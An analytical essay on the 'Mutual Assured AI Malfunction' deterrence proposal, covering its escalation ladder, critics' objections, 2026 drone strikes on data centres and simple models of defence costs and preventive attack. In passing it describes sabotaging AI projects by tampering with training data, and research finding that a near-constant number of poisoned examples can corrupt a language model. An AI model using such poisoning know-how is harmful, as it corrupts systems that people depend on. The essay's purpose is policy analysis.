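*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can keep the peace by staying able to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

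The concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it might locate every hidden missile launcher or build a working missile shield, and could then dictate terms to everyone else. A state that built it and lost control of it would also endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop such a project if they distrust either the intentions or the competence of the state running it.

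The deterrent is a series of possible attacks of increasing severity. A rival begins with espionage, to learn what the project is doing. It may then turn to covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with the training data or hackers quietly spoil a training run. The next step is an open cyberattack on cooling or power, followed by missile strikes on data centres, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. The final step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. A state that expects its rivals to escalate as far as they need to has little to gain from a bid for dominance.

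*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. Some evidence supports this for covert sabotage. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research finding that the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant however large the training set is.

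Hendrycks and colleagues expect the arrangement to need maintenance. They want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other, place data centres far from cities and open them to some inspection. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres against sabotage, which they compare with the ABM Treaty. They doubt that fortification would work. By their account, burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push its cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be exposed to insiders, hackers and attack during construction.

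The older theory suggests that MAIM is unlikely to keep the peace, because both states find attack cheaper than defence, which gives a compound balance that favours attack. But MAIM avoids part of the danger because striking first doesn't disarm the victim. A state that loses a data centre still has its missiles and hackers, and can destroy the attacker's data centre in return. That protection will weaken if states come to depend on AI for their hacking, because an attack on a data centre would then also destroy some of the means of retaliation.

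### Open to states, closed to thieves

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), recommends keeping AI projects easy for rival states to sabotage while guarding model weights closely against terrorists and other rogue actors. These aims are compatible in principle, since a company at RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) should be able to stop criminal syndicates but not a capable intelligence service.

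It would be hard to deliberately maintain security that stops criminals but not states. A company can't leave open only the flaws that governments will find, and AI is giving smaller groups hacking abilities that few people outside governments used to have. By 2028, keeping criminals out may take defences that would stop many states today.

Those defences would also change which kinds of sabotage are possible. An isolated network with supervised staff obstructs spies and covert saboteurs as well as thieves, but limits on outbound data don't protect against missiles. A rival that can no longer use covert sabotage must choose between open attack and doing nothing, and its spies can no longer see what the project is doing to inform that choice. Strong digital security without any other reassurance could therefore make sabotage rarer but more violent.

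### Objections to MAIM

Critics began replying within weeks. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, requires a state to attack before the harm occurs, based on a forecast, which makes it closer to a doctrine of preventive war. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to act unless the other side does something unmistakable. The three also doubted that sabotage would be reliable if developers spread their computing across many sites.

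David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the red line is too vague and comes too late. The proposal is mainly concerned with a project in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors with little human involvement. But AI already helps with ordinary research, so there is no obvious point at which normal work becomes a bid for dominance. If the process is as fast as feared, a rival may have no time to react after it begins. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at something rivals can check.

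Even with a clear line, states may struggle to see whether a rival has crossed it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in the magazine AI Frontiers that states could easily misjudge each other's progress. A rival might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. This objection grows stronger as training gets cheaper, because a dangerous project may eventually fit in a building that nobody is watching.

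Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in the same magazine that deterrence doesn't need a perfectly sharp line, since nuclear deterrence never had one, and that intelligence services have many ways to find out what a large AI project is doing. The second point is convincing for now, because a project with thousands of employees and hundreds of megawatts of power is hard to hide, and today's companies can't reliably keep a determined state out. The first point is weaker. Vague nuclear red lines worked partly because neither superpower had much to gain by attacking early. Under MAIM, an uncertain state may fear that if it waits for better evidence, it will lose its chance to act.

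Rivals have not yet tested any of this. Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack by one leading AI power on another's most advanced project, but that would be true whether defences were working or irrelevant.

### Drones over the data centres

Events in March 2026 provided evidence about the more violent steps of the ladder. On 1 March, after the United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another damaged a third site in Bahrain without hitting it directly. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water from fire-fighting caused further damage. The sites' guards, fences and cameras could not protect them from drones.

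AWS divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE, which was more than the system could handle. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists disruptions at three large banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing company Careem. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there, and AWS declined to comment on the claim. If the Guard was telling the truth, this was an example of the command-post problem, in which an exposed data centre attracts an attack because the attacker thinks an army uses it.

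In April an attack on a second zone shut down the Bahrain region. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere, as AWS had advised, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but a claim by one side in a war is weak evidence. In September AWS announced that it couldn't restore access to Bahrain or to one of the UAE zones, and that data stored only there was inaccessible. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) reports that AWS expects to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

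Iran also threatened AI infrastructure more directly. About a month after the first strikes, it named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets. It then released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi. Iran did not strike it. It may have feared the response, doubted that its drones would get through, or had better targets.

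Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centres too. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Mint's *Decoded* reports that the sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, and that the strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. Ukraine also struck a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. In another attack, drones knocked out parts of a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes as the country's biggest.

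The quotation in the headline of Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) is an overstatement. The A100 dates from 2020, and The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) notes that Russia was already short of chips and electricity. Sanctions make the lost chips hard to replace, but the long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain, according to Mint.

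These cases are strong evidence that a state can cheaply disable a large data centre within its reach. They give less support to the idea that MAIM would keep the peace. Russia and Ukraine both had vulnerable data centres, but each side's ability to retaliate did not stop the attacks. However, the two were already at war and neither was attacking a bid for superintelligence, so these cases do not show that MAIM would fail in the situation it is meant for.

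### The price of protecting a large site

None of these reports gives the cost of the drones or the repairs, so this calculation is rough. Estimates for Iran's common attack drones are usually in the tens of thousands of dollars each. Suppose 100 drones at $50,000 each attack a site, and each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time. By the missile-defence formula from Garfinkel and Dafoe, firing four interceptors at each drone reduces the expected number of hits to 0.16. The drones cost $5 million in total. The 400 interceptors cost $20 million if each is the same price as a drone, or $1.6 billion at $4 million each, roughly the price of an American Patriot missile.

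The attacker has the advantage in both cases, but defence may still be worth the cost. Even $1.6 billion spent on defence is about 5% of the price of Stargate UAE, and with cheap interceptors the share is below 0.1%.

The owner can also spread its chips over several sites. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes plans to replace most of a 5-gigawatt campus with a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering underground sites, air defences and blast-resistant concrete. The article relies on six unnamed sources, who did not establish what the changes would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

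Dispersal limits what a single successful attack can destroy, but it makes air defence more expensive. If the 100 drones could attack any one of ten sites, each site needs its own 400 interceptors. This costs $200 million in total with the cheap interceptors and $16 billion with the expensive ones, which is more than half the price of Stargate UAE. Dispersal also gives thieves more ways in.

The Gulf attacks are weaker evidence about countries that are farther from their enemies. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, warns that the same reasoning applies to the more than 300 data centres in northern Virginia, near the Pentagon. An ocean protects them from most cheap drones, but an attacker could smuggle drones close in trucks, as Ukraine did in Russia. She suggests extending Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, to cover AI data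 centres. A rival that already feared both the shield and the AI project under it might find the combination especially threatening.

### The last chance to attack

Defences take years to build, and a rival can usually see them coming. If those defences will soon put a feared project out of reach, the rival has an incentive to act before they are finished, as in Van Evera's account of closing windows.

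Suppose state B thinks there is a 20% chance that state A's project will turn out to be a serious threat. If the project is a threat and nobody stops it, B loses 100 units. If B attacks, it loses 10 units to retaliation, whether or not the attack works. An attack today would have an 80% chance of stopping the project. B can also wait a year, find out whether the project is dangerous and attack only if it is.

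If B attacks now, its average loss is 10 + (0.2 × 0.2 × 100) = 14 units. If an attack next year would still have a 60% chance of working, the average loss from waiting is 0.2 × (10 + 0.4 × 100) = 10 units, so B waits. But if A's new defences will cut that chance to 10%, the average loss from waiting rises to 20 units. B is then better off attacking now, even though it thinks the project is probably harmless.

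In general, B attacks early if

q × L × (s₁ − s₂) > C × (1 − q)

Here q is the chance that the project is dangerous, L is B's loss if it is, C is the cost of attacking, and s₁ and s₂ are the chances that an attack succeeds now and later. (The formula assumes that B would attack later if it learned the project was dangerous. Where a later attack would cost more than it saved, the table assumes that B would accept the loss instead.)

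| Situation | Average cost of attacking now | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack will fall from 80% to 60% | 14 | 10 |
| It will fall from 80% to 10% | 14 | 20 |
| It will fall to 10%, but inspectors find only a 5% chance of danger | 11 | 5 |
| It will fall to 10%, and inspectors find a 50% chance of danger | 20 | 50 |
| It will fall to 10%, but B has protected its own AI, so it would lose only 40 | 11.6 | 8 |
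| The same, and B's defences also halve the cost of retaliation | 6.6 | 8 |

In this example, a state that builds its defences early, while rivals think its AI is unlikely to threaten them, gives them little reason to attack. The danger of attack is much greater if the state waits until its project frightens rivals and then rushes to fortify it. Both q and L are beliefs, as they were for the leaders of 1914, and officials raise them by describing every advance in AI as a step towards permanent dominance.

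States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes in some cases and held back in others. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating, arguing that a later attack would spread radioactive material. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, is the closest parallel to a buried data centre. Its location created pressure for an early attack. In 2012 the Israeli defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" in which an attack would no longer work. Israel did not attack the plant then. In a 2015 agreement, Iran promised to stop enriching uranium there and admitted inspectors, which eased the pressure until the United States left the agreement in 2018.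 American aircraft bombed the plant in 2025, so the mountain had not made it permanently safe.

### Would rivals accept limits?

Rivals have sometimes agreed to stay vulnerable. The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, lasted thirty years until the United States withdrew in 2002, and each side checked the other mostly by satellite. A promise not to bury data centres or surround them with interceptors could be checked in a similar way, because construction on that scale is visible from space. But missile defences worked poorly in the 1970s, so the superpowers gave up little by limiting them. Governments that have watched drones wreck data centres in the Gulf would find it harder to leave their own exposed.

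Rivals have also accepted inspections at sensitive or privately owned sites. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The United States and China both let international inspectors into commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These cases are only partial precedents for AI, because missiles and chemicals are easier to identify than the purpose of a training run, and China has never allowed the United States to inspect its nuclear weapons.

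The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. The deal shows that a customer will accept such terms from a supplier, but a rival that can make its own chips, even worse ones, is in a stronger position to refuse them.

Strengthening both sides' defences at the same pace would require less trust. The draft SL5 standard is public, so a Chinese developer could adopt much of it without negotiating with anyone. Common standards could stop one side from pulling far ahead in protection, and a state whose own AI is secure has less to lose from a rival's progress. However, such a state may also have less to fear from retaliation (see the last row of the table). Strengthening defences together is therefore safer if each side can also check what the other is building.

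Inspection creates a security risk because it gives more people access to the data centre. A foreign official who can examine a training run closely enough to judge its purpose may also learn the algorithmic insights behind it. Inspectors could learn less if they only counted chips, measured electricity use and checked what enters and leaves the site, as inspectors did at the Votkinsk missile plant. These checks would suit an agreement on the size of AI projects much better than one on their purpose.
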